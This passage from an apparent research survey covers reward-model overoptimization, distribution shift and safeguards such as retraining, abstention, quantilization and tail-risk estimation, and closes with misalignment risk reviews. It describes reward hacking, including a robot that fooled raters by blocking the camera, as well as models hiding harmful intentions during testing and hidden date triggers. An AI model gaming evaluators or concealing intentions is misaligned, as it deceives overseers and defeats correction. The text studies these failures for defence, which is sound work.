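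*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric reason for this pattern. The achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in one fixed direction. If the proxy and the true reward increase in roughly the same direction, raising the proxy at first raises the true reward too. Once the policy reaches a face, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward.

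### Measurements of overoptimization

Overoptimization means that the true objective gets worse as a proxy for it improves. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

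The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

Gold score = d(a − b · d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization against them did less damage. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

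Independent noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, as the normal example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs leaving the proxy's training distribution. For instance, a proxy may learn from its data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after extra text stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curves without testing it directly. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

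The same pattern appears with newer models and a different kind of evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the model's answers to separate test questions. On hard medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while its score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

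A constant bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed along with the answers, but they think it more likely that the models exploited the training judge, partly because the answers became more like templates. For models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average science score over the last 200 steps was 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points below the peak, so the damage did not grow steadily with model size.

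More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. If the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

Gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful amount of optimization by only about 2.3 nats. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by 37%.

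Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The bound explains why the gain stops growing, but it does not predict that the true reward will fall.

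### Evaluator errors with heavy tails

The exponential formula works only if very high scores are rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for many financial returns. If the scores are heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every positive β. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence, because it needs to produce outputs with extreme scores only occasionally.

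Suppose the chance that the evaluator's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces them in one output in a thousand raises the average error by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.013 nats. If the error followed a normal distribution with the same variance, the same rise would require a divergence of 1.5 nats. If value is independent of error, the new policy's outputs are no better on average than the original's, even though their average score is much higher.

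Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit if value and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and value has no upper limit.

The tails of reward models seem closer to the favourable case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores looked roughly normal in most samples. They also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score extremely highly. Using the best input they found for 1% of outputs would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rarer extremes may exist.

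This leaves the decline that Gao and colleagues observed unexplained. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is that error and value are not independent. In their example, value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator is right on average at every level of value. It makes no errors on outputs with a value above 1 or below −1, but its errors on those in between have a standard deviation of 2. Of the outputs with a score above 4, fewer than one in 500 have a value above 4, and the rest have a value between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of the selected outputs tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because outputs with values near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion that stricter selection eventually stops helping still holds.

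*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on Rényi divergence still bounds the reward where a limit on KL divergence fails. Rényi divergence gives more weight than KL divergence does to outputs that have become much more common. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence that also limits how much a shift can raise a learner's error rate. The experiments added heavy tails artificially or attacked the reward model, so they do not show how often heavy-tailed errors occur in ordinary training.

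### When the shift comes from outside

A shift in users or tasks is not inherently related to the learner's errors. Suppose a translation program makes errors on 5.5% of technical texts and 0.5% of everyday messages, and technical texts make up 10% of its work. Its overall error rate is 1%. If new customers raise the technical share to 50%, the error rate rises to 3%. If they lower the technical share to 2%, the error rate falls to 0.6%. If they write about new subjects that the program handles as well as the old ones, the error rate stays at 1%. The covariance between the density ratio and the errors is positive in the first case, negative in the second and zero in the third.

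An outside shift therefore does harm only if errors and novelty share a cause. They often do, because the learner has few examples to learn from when a kind of text is rare in training. Similarly, scans from a new hospital can look unfamiliar and also lack a misleading feature that the learner relied on, such as a doctor's ink mark. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy usually falls on new data, and these shared causes explain why. But rare inputs can also be easy, and a network that has learned a general rule may apply it correctly to inputs it has never seen.

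*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) writes both kinds of shift in one notation. Here, an input is "hard" if the policy does worse on it. Under an outside shift, the policy's average value falls linearly as the share of hard inputs rises. Under optimization, that share rises with optimization pressure only if hard inputs tend to score higher than the rest.

| Property | Optimization against a flawed evaluator | Shift from outside |
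|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Overrated outputs become more common because of their scores | Errors become more or less common, depending on which inputs arrive |
| Direction | The selected outputs tend to be worth less than their scores suggest | The learner's flaw sets the direction, if there is one |
| Compounding | Each update starts from outputs that the previous one favoured | Errors build up only if the learner's actions change later inputs |
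| More pressure | Evaluator error tends to grow, and true value may fall | A larger shift may raise or lower the error rate |

Optimization selects outputs that the evaluator overrates, so the errors lean in one direction even when they start out balanced. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The selected outputs share whatever features the evaluator overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Optimization against it would favour apologies in answers on every subject. A learner's errors under an outside shift can be just as uniform, as when a network misses cancers in patients without ink marks, but the shift did not create that direction.

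Distribution shift and optimization against a flawed evaluator differ most clearly in how they compound. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step changed a policy that earlier steps had already changed. A new group of users produces no such growth. An agent that gets lost can also change its own later inputs, but no score steers it towards states where it will make more errors.

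Greater capability can also affect the two problems in opposite ways. It usually reduces the harm from a learner's ordinary lack of skill on unfamiliar inputs, but it can increase the harm from pursuing a flawed objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, a random policy is safe because doing much damage takes skill, while a highly capable agent brings about catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that acted at random would be unlikely to disable a power grid, since even getting a change to the software accepted takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The theorem depends on assumptions about the environment, including that optimizing an unrelated objective does far more damage than acting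 at random, so it does not establish how capable a real system would have to be to cause catastrophe.

### Where the distinction fails

Learner error and evaluator bias can't be cleanly separated when the evaluator is itself a trained model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The proxies were trained on those labels, so their disagreements with the gold model were learner errors. The language model trained against a proxy then produced inputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. The standard demonstration of optimization against a flawed evaluator therefore also demonstrates distribution shift concentrating a learner's errors.

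*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model's failure on optimized outputs the alignment analogue of covariate shift, a change in how common different inputs are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a reward model's accuracy on the original answers does not guarantee that it will behave well on the answers optimization produces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from a traffic simulation, in which a policy that exploited its proxy reward made cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the density ratio for that behaviour was very large.

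The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that bounds the error on shifted inputs also helps bound the loss from selecting with an imperfect reward model. In the bound derived in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), the inequality gives a term of √(1 + χ²) times the reward model's typical error on the original outputs. In the normal example with β = 2, √(1 + χ²) is about 55, although the average error rises by only 2. As with model S, the bound is loose when errors are scattered.

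Direct alignment methods have no separate evaluator, because they train a language model on people's preferences without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to existing ones. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. The learner had learned a flawed standard from its data and then moved towards outputs where the flaw mattered.

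A system can also select for its own errors after training has ended. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a planner like this compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimate for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The search will reliably pick a plan with a large positive error, so the chosen plan will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, compared with 1.5 if the planner had considered only ten plans.

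If the plans are all equally good, this makes the planner overconfident but does no other harm. It does more harm when the planner overrates bad plans the most, for example because they lead to situations it has never seen. A wider search is then more likely to find such a plan. The cause is still a learner error on an unfamiliar input, but the planner's search for a high score has produced the shift.

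### How alike distribution shift makes them

Distribution shift alone can sometimes give a learner's errors most of the features that make evaluator bias dangerous, as with the missed cancers in patients without ink marks. An outside process can even select for errors without an attacker. If doctors read the easy scans themselves and sent only the ambiguous ones to a classifier, the density ratio would rise with difficulty, much as it rises with the score under optimization. It would then be a mistake to treat the learner's errors as harmless noise just because no optimizer is involved.

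One argument against treating distribution shift and optimization as the same is that fixing a flaw has different effects under each. Suppose the hypothetical evaluator with one kind of overrated output also wrongly gives a score of 4 to a second kind, which also makes up 0.1% of the original outputs. At β = 2, the second kind makes up 9% of all outputs. If the developers correct the scores of the first kind, the second kind's share rises to 29%, because optimization moves probability to the outputs with the next-highest scores. Under an outside shift, correcting a learner's errors on one kind of input leaves the frequency of every other kind unchanged, so the overall error rate falls by the full amount those errors contributed.

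This important difference depends on whether something selects for errors, regardless of whether they belong to a learner or an evaluator. A learned reward model under heavy optimization and a planner that searches widely are both subject to such selection, which is the harder problem. A classifier whose new users arrive for reasons unrelated to its errors usually is not, even if its error rate after the shift is very high.

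When an evaluator's bias comes from people's own judgments, collecting more of the same judgments would not correct it. Ngo and colleagues cite a robot that was trained on human ratings to grasp a ball with a claw. The robot instead placed the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. By contrast, a learner that fails on unfamiliar scans can improve once someone supplies correct labels for them.

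## Ways to limit concentrated failures

Retraining a learner on correct labels takes time, and the learner keeps failing until it takes effect. Retraining therefore suits cases where a limited number of mistakes does little harm. If a single mistake could do irreversible damage, developers have to prevent it instead.

### Retraining when mistakes are affordable

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers don't need to anticipate difficult inputs in such situations, because they can train on whatever inputs arrive. The system may do badly for a while after a shift, but it does little harm in total before it adapts.

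Suppose model C handles 10,000 requests a day and always fails on one rare kind. If a shift raises that kind to 30% of requests, the model fails 3,000 times a day. If the developers take two days to collect correct answers and retrain it, the loss stops after 6,000 failures, which cost £6,000 at £1 each.

The formal version compares the system with an aligned model, which does what its designers want. Let T be the number of decisions and k the number that pass before developers can train on a given decision. Let ρ be the most that any one output can change the expected outcome, if the system behaves as intended from then on. The goal is

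Total loss compared with an aligned model = O(ρ · k · √T)

where O hides a constant factor. For example, if the constant is 1, ρ is £10 and k is 100, the loss is at most £1 million over a million decisions, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is at most £10 million, or 10p per decision.

Christiano shows that the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, which training can try to reduce directly. If the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, gradient descent keeps the sum within the limit. A neural network's loss is not convex, so this part of the argument is not a proof. Christiano still expects a similar result, because any difficulty in finding a good model should also limit the performance of the aligned model in the comparison, but would change this view if experiments contradicted it.

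The argument also assumes a perfect objective, because retraining would reinforce an evaluator's bias. Christiano chose the low-stakes case partly because it leaves finding a good objective as the main difficulty. Even when each decision has low stakes, thousands of small changes can make things worse if people don't understand what AI systems are doing and so don't recognize the changes as mistakes.

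If a single failure on C's rare kind of request could destroy £1 billion, ρ would be at least £1 billion and the limit would be useless. Retraining would begin only after the first loss. DAgger, which asks an expert to label the states a learner reaches, has the same weakness, because the learner has to reach a state before the expert can label it. Retraining might not work at all if the system could corrupt its own training data or take resources out of human control, and the low-stakes assumption rules out systems that can do so quickly.

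### Training against catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano proposed a formal goal for the irreversible cases. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The goal measures the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if none occurs. The agent should do about as well as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

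In training, the developers can consult an oracle, perhaps a human analyst, that judges whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The agent can't consult it in deployment, where there is no time. But the oracle can also judge invented records, so training can cover situations that have never occurred. With unlimited use of the oracle, the procedure is simple:

1. Search every possible environment for one in which the agent acts catastrophically.
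2. If there is one, add the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and search again.
3. If there is none, let the agent act in the real world.

This process ends after a limited number of corrections if the learner is competent. It does not depend on the training distribution, so a shift cannot introduce a plausible situation that the search missed. But the search is impossibly long, because an environment described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ versions.

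Adversarial training replaces the full search with a second model that tries to construct situations in which the agent fails. The agent starts work once the adversary has failed to construct such a situation in a set number of attempts. This guarantees nothing if the agent meets a situation in deployment that the adversary could not construct. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and could not work alone.

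The oracle is another weak point, because a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent. The goal also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. A commenter pointed out that no such policy exists if the oracle judges outcomes alone, because an environment could produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent did. So the oracle has to judge the agent's decision, given what the agent could have known.

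### Declining to answer

A learner can avoid some mistakes without knowing the right answer if it detects that its training data do not determine it. Some networks tend towards a cautious default on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser and colleagues gave a method with a guarantee for this problem, which they call PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q.

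The learner receives labelled inputs from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution Q. It returns a classifier, h, and a set of inputs on which h may answer. On all other inputs it abstains. With high probability, a PQ learner must satisfy

Share of P on which it abstains ≤ ε

Share of Q on which it answers wrongly ≤ ε

There is no limit on how often the learner abstains under Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, abstaining on everything may be the only safe choice.

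For a task with two possible answers, their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the deployment inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, reject the inputs on which they disagree and repeat step 2 on the rest.
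4. Otherwise stop. From then on, h answers an input only if all the classifiers found in step 2 agree with it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, because each round rejects more than a share ε of the sample. If ε is 5%, there are fewer than 20 rounds. Each search is an ordinary training problem in which the training inputs keep their labels and the deployment inputs get the opposite of h's predictions as labels.

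The method works because the correct rule is one of the possible classifiers. It agrees with h on the training data, since h classifies all of those data correctly. If it disagreed with h on more than a fraction ε of the accepted deployment inputs, step 2 would find at least that much disagreement and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Suppose the training sample happens to include none of the rare requests that model C gets wrong, but they make up 30% of the deployment sample. With ε at 5%, Rejectron would limit C's wrong answers to 5% of the deployment sample, down from 30%, without anyone having to label the rare requests.

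The basic guarantee requires that the learner can represent the correct rule and that this rule stays the same after the shift. When the classifiers are very flexible, many of them can fit the training data and still disagree on almost any new input, so the learner may abstain far more often than it needs to.

### Stopping partway through a task

An agent could apply Rejectron at every step of a task, but the possible errors add up, so the data needed for its guarantee grows with the square of the task's length. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, avoid this by treating each attempt as a whole. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from recordings of an expert's states and actions in the training environment, and of only the expert's states in the new one. For a self-driving car, the recordings from the new environment might be public dashcam footage from another city,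 which does not record how the drivers steered.

For policies that always take the same action in the same state, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep every policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. Choose any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the other policies as validators. For any policy kept in step 1, the validators must nearly always object no later than that policy's first disagreement with the base policy.
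4. Follow the base policy until a validator would act differently, then stop.

The policies kept in step 1 include the expert's, though the algorithm doesn't identify which one it is. So the validators will usually stop the agent before it does anything the expert wouldn't do. Until then, the agent and the expert visit the same states and perform equally well.

In the coin game, for example, "run to the right" and "go to the coin" both fit what the agent saw in training. If the base policy followed one rule and a validator followed the other, the agent would stop where their routes separated instead of running past the coin.

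Goel and colleagues prove two properties. Completeness means that the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and soundness means that it adds little to the expert's cost in the new environment before it stops. If there are as many recordings in each set as n, and M possible policies, both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the maximum cost) are at most roughly

√(ln M / n)

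up to logarithmic factors. The length of the task does not appear separately, and neither does the size of the shift. Goel and colleagues also show that this rate is close to the best possible.

The guarantee requires much more data than ordinary imitation without a shift. With 1,000 possible policies and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the full theorem needs about a million recordings of each kind to limit stopping to 0.5% of familiar attempts and the extra cost to about 5% of the maximum. In the example of Foster and colleagues' bound, 1,000 recordings were enough to limit the loss to 8.5%. Here, the same number gives a limit on the extra cost above 100% of the maximum, which is too high to be informative.

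Some policies choose at random among several actions, so a single disagreement means little. For these, SeqRejectron adds up how far the base policy's probabilities are from a validator's at each step, measured by

d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a))

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. The agent stops when the total exceeds a set budget. If one policy chooses between two actions at 50:50 and the other at 60:40, d² is about 0.005 per step. With a budget of 0.1, the agent would stop at the 20th such step.

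Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on five simulated tasks, with 30 demonstrations for each. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. The table shows what share of the performance gap between the imitator and the expert these handovers closed in the changed environment, and how often the agent stopped in the original one.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Stopped in original environment |
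|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only in the pendulum task. When the agent stopped in 5% of familiar attempts at that task, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap, while validators picked at random left 27%. In the other tasks, random validators and a simple vote of all the trained policies did about as well as SeqRejectron. The experiments therefore support stopping on disagreement in general more strongly than they support SeqRejectron's way of choosing validators.

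The method also depends on stopping in time. When the researchers gave the walking figure one shove at the start, handing over to the expert recovered none of the lost performance, because the later states looked familiar. In a version of Space Invaders, a late handover did worse than letting the imitator continue. A handover also assumes that an expert is always available at no cost. Without an expert, the theorem covers only the agent's performance before it stops, so a car that stops in the middle of a motorway can still count as safe.

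The need for recordings from the new environment is the most serious restriction. They may not exist before deployment, and nobody can collect them for an unforeseen shift. Even with them, a large shift can make the agent stop in nearly every attempt. If the total variation distance between the expert's state sequences in the two environments is 30%, the agent's stopping rate may rise by about 30 percentage points in the new one.

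### Why ensembles can miss shared errors

An ensemble is a group of models that answer together. It can reduce errors by averaging, or it can abstain when its members disagree. Both uses depend on the members making different mistakes. If k models have errors with the same variance, σ², and any two have a correlation of r, then

Variance of the average error = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging three models with independent errors cuts the variance by two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.77, the figure reported for three language models' forecasts, it cuts the variance by only 15%. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total reduction above 23%.

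An ensemble used as an alarm gives no warning when its members all make the same mistake, as Goel and colleagues saw in practice. In BipedalWalker, validators trained like the base policy, on resampled demonstrations, closed only 16% of the gap, while validators also trained to disagree with the base policy on recordings from the new environment closed 51%. At one difficulty setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so the validators trained only on resampled demonstrations all learned to take that action and never stopped the agent.

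So developers may gain more by searching for models that disagree than by training more models in the same way. But they need some idea of where to look for disagreement, and Rejectron and SeqRejectron get this from unlabelled deployment inputs.

### Limiting how far optimization can go

A system that searches for high-scoring actions produces some of its own distribution shift. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a way to limit this shift. The system starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a careful person might take. It ranks these actions by estimated value, takes the top fraction q, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

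No action becomes more than 1/q times as common as it was, so the largest density ratio is 1/q. By the same arithmetic that bounds a learner's error rate after a shift,

Expected cost ≤ (1/q) × Expected cost under the trusted distribution

This holds for any cost that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought to measure. Suppose one in a million of a careful person's actions would cause a disaster. With q at 1%, at most one in 10,000 of the system's actions would cause one, however badly it estimates their value. Taylor also proved that quantilization gets the highest estimated value of any method that offers this protection against every possible cost.

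A smaller q improves results if the estimates are right but increases risk if they are wrong. The table uses the earlier hypothetical evaluator, which scores 0.1% of outputs as 5 when they are worth −5 and scores the rest correctly.

| q | Limit on the rise in cost | Average true value, accurate evaluator | Average true value, flawed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.7 | 1.9 |
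| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.4 | −5.0 |

With an accurate evaluator, choosing q = 10% instead of 0.1% loses almost half of the average value. With the flawed evaluator, q = 0.1% is disastrous because the overrated outputs fill almost all of the top fraction. At q = 1% they make up 10% of it, and the average output is still much better than an unoptimized one. The exponential reweighting described earlier never got above about 0.5 with this evaluator at the pressures shown, because it puts no fixed limit on how much more common an overrated output can become.

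Quantilization loses the most performance where good actions are very rare, because the limit that makes disasters rare applies equally to unusually good plans. If one in a million of the trusted plans would solve a hard problem, quantilization with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such a plan on each attempt.

Quantilization also doesn't protect against changes in the environment. It limits the system's expected harm to a multiple of the expected harm from the trusted actions, measured in the situation where the system uses them. If careful people's habits become dangerous in a new environment, and 1% of them now lead to disaster, the limit on the chance of disaster with q at 1% is 100%. The trusted distribution may itself be a model trained to imitate people, in which case its errors on unfamiliar inputs count towards the harm from the trusted actions.

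Quantilizing repeatedly weakens the protection further. A system that quantilizes ten successive steps with q at 10% can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

Random testing cannot rule out failures that are too rare to be likely to appear in the sample. If a model passes a billion random tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on the tested distribution is below about three in a billion. If the failing inputs became a million times as common in deployment, the failure rate could reach 0.3%.

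The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such failures without finding an input that causes one. The method takes a model, a distribution of inputs and a catastrophe detector, a second program that flags catastrophic outputs. It analyses the model's internal structure for combinations of conditions that would lead to a catastrophe.

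In one example, an output is catastrophic only if its internal representation is very large in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers might identify a feature of the model behind each direction and find that each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

No tester could find such an input by chance, but each of the 20 features is common enough to measure.

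The probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ that all 20 features are active at once assumes that they are independent. If the same inputs activated all 20, the probability would be 1%. A shift could also raise the probability. If each feature became active on half of all inputs and they stayed independent, it would be about one in a million.

Researchers can make the estimate by modeling the network layer by layer. They start with a simple description of the inputs, such as a multivariate normal distribution, and calculate the closest distribution of the same kind after each layer. The distribution after the last layer gives the estimated probability of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed, partly because the errors at different layers can be correlated. For example, one layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer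 might compute it again and check that the two answers match. They always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips would estimate the chance of a match at 50%.

The estimates could be imprecise and still distinguish a model that deliberately hides harmful intentions during testing from one with no such intentions. The deceptive model might sometimes mistake a test for real use. Such mistakes could be far too rare for testers to see, but they would still make catastrophe much more likely than in the other model.

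The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that distribution shift remains a weakness of its approach. Each estimate applies to one distribution of inputs, so developers may learn very little from it about the inputs in deployment. Adding random noise to the training inputs widens the distribution, but the catastrophic inputs in it may be unrealistic. Testers could use other AI systems to generate more plausible ones. Neither method would help if a deceptive model expected a particular opportunity that the testers did not know about and could not imitate. The researchers hope eventually to understand the distribution of future inputs as well as the model does, which is a much larger task than estimating a probability.

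*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes later experiments on a simple form of the problem, using language models with one, two or four layers. A model giving its highest score to a particular word, such as "tree", stood in for a catastrophe. The researchers chose words for which this happened at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about the computation needed to run the model 100,000 times, and ran a billion samples to find the true probabilities.

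The best method that used the models' internals split each sample's final internal state into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 samples gave a million artificial ones. This did better than guessing a constant, which is nearly all that plain sampling can do for events so rare. Importance sampling did better still. It draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common, then uses the density ratio to correct for the change. The same arithmetic relates error rates in training and deployment, but here it is used to estimate the probability of a rare error rather than to predict its rise.

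The researchers then turned to simpler networks with random weights. For one-layer networks, they found a method that uses no sampling and proved that its accuracy improves at least as fast as sampling's. Hilton reported in October 2025 that they were close to a similar result for several layers. Trained networks will be much harder, because training gives them a lot of structure that the method would have to find and use.

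This work rests on the conjecture that a method that reasons from structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well, provided someone points out the relevant structure. The condition matters because a model could contain a hidden trigger that no efficient method can detect unaided. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they could randomize the details they don't know, such as the president's name. The estimate would then include the chance that some combination of these details leads the model to infer that the year is 2032.

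An audience member asked why we should expect to learn anything about an adversarial distribution from the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary one. Hilton replied that any kind of adversarial training has the same problem, because it depends on someone coming up with plausible situations. That is a fair answer, but it means that tail-risk estimation makes dangerous inputs easier to find while still requiring us to know roughly where to look.

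### What a current risk assessment can rule out

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the assessment, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe pervasive misalignment that it had not discovered. It claimed that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low, but acknowledged that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Model C's errors are the simplest case of a context-dependent fault, and they are similarly hard to find.

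METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

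The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, so it is not an independent test of the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during the publication process. Their doubts also fit the wider state of the field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret because training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

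Limited capability is a weaker reassurance than reliable behaviour, because it disappears as models improve and is hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the assessment covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the results did not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
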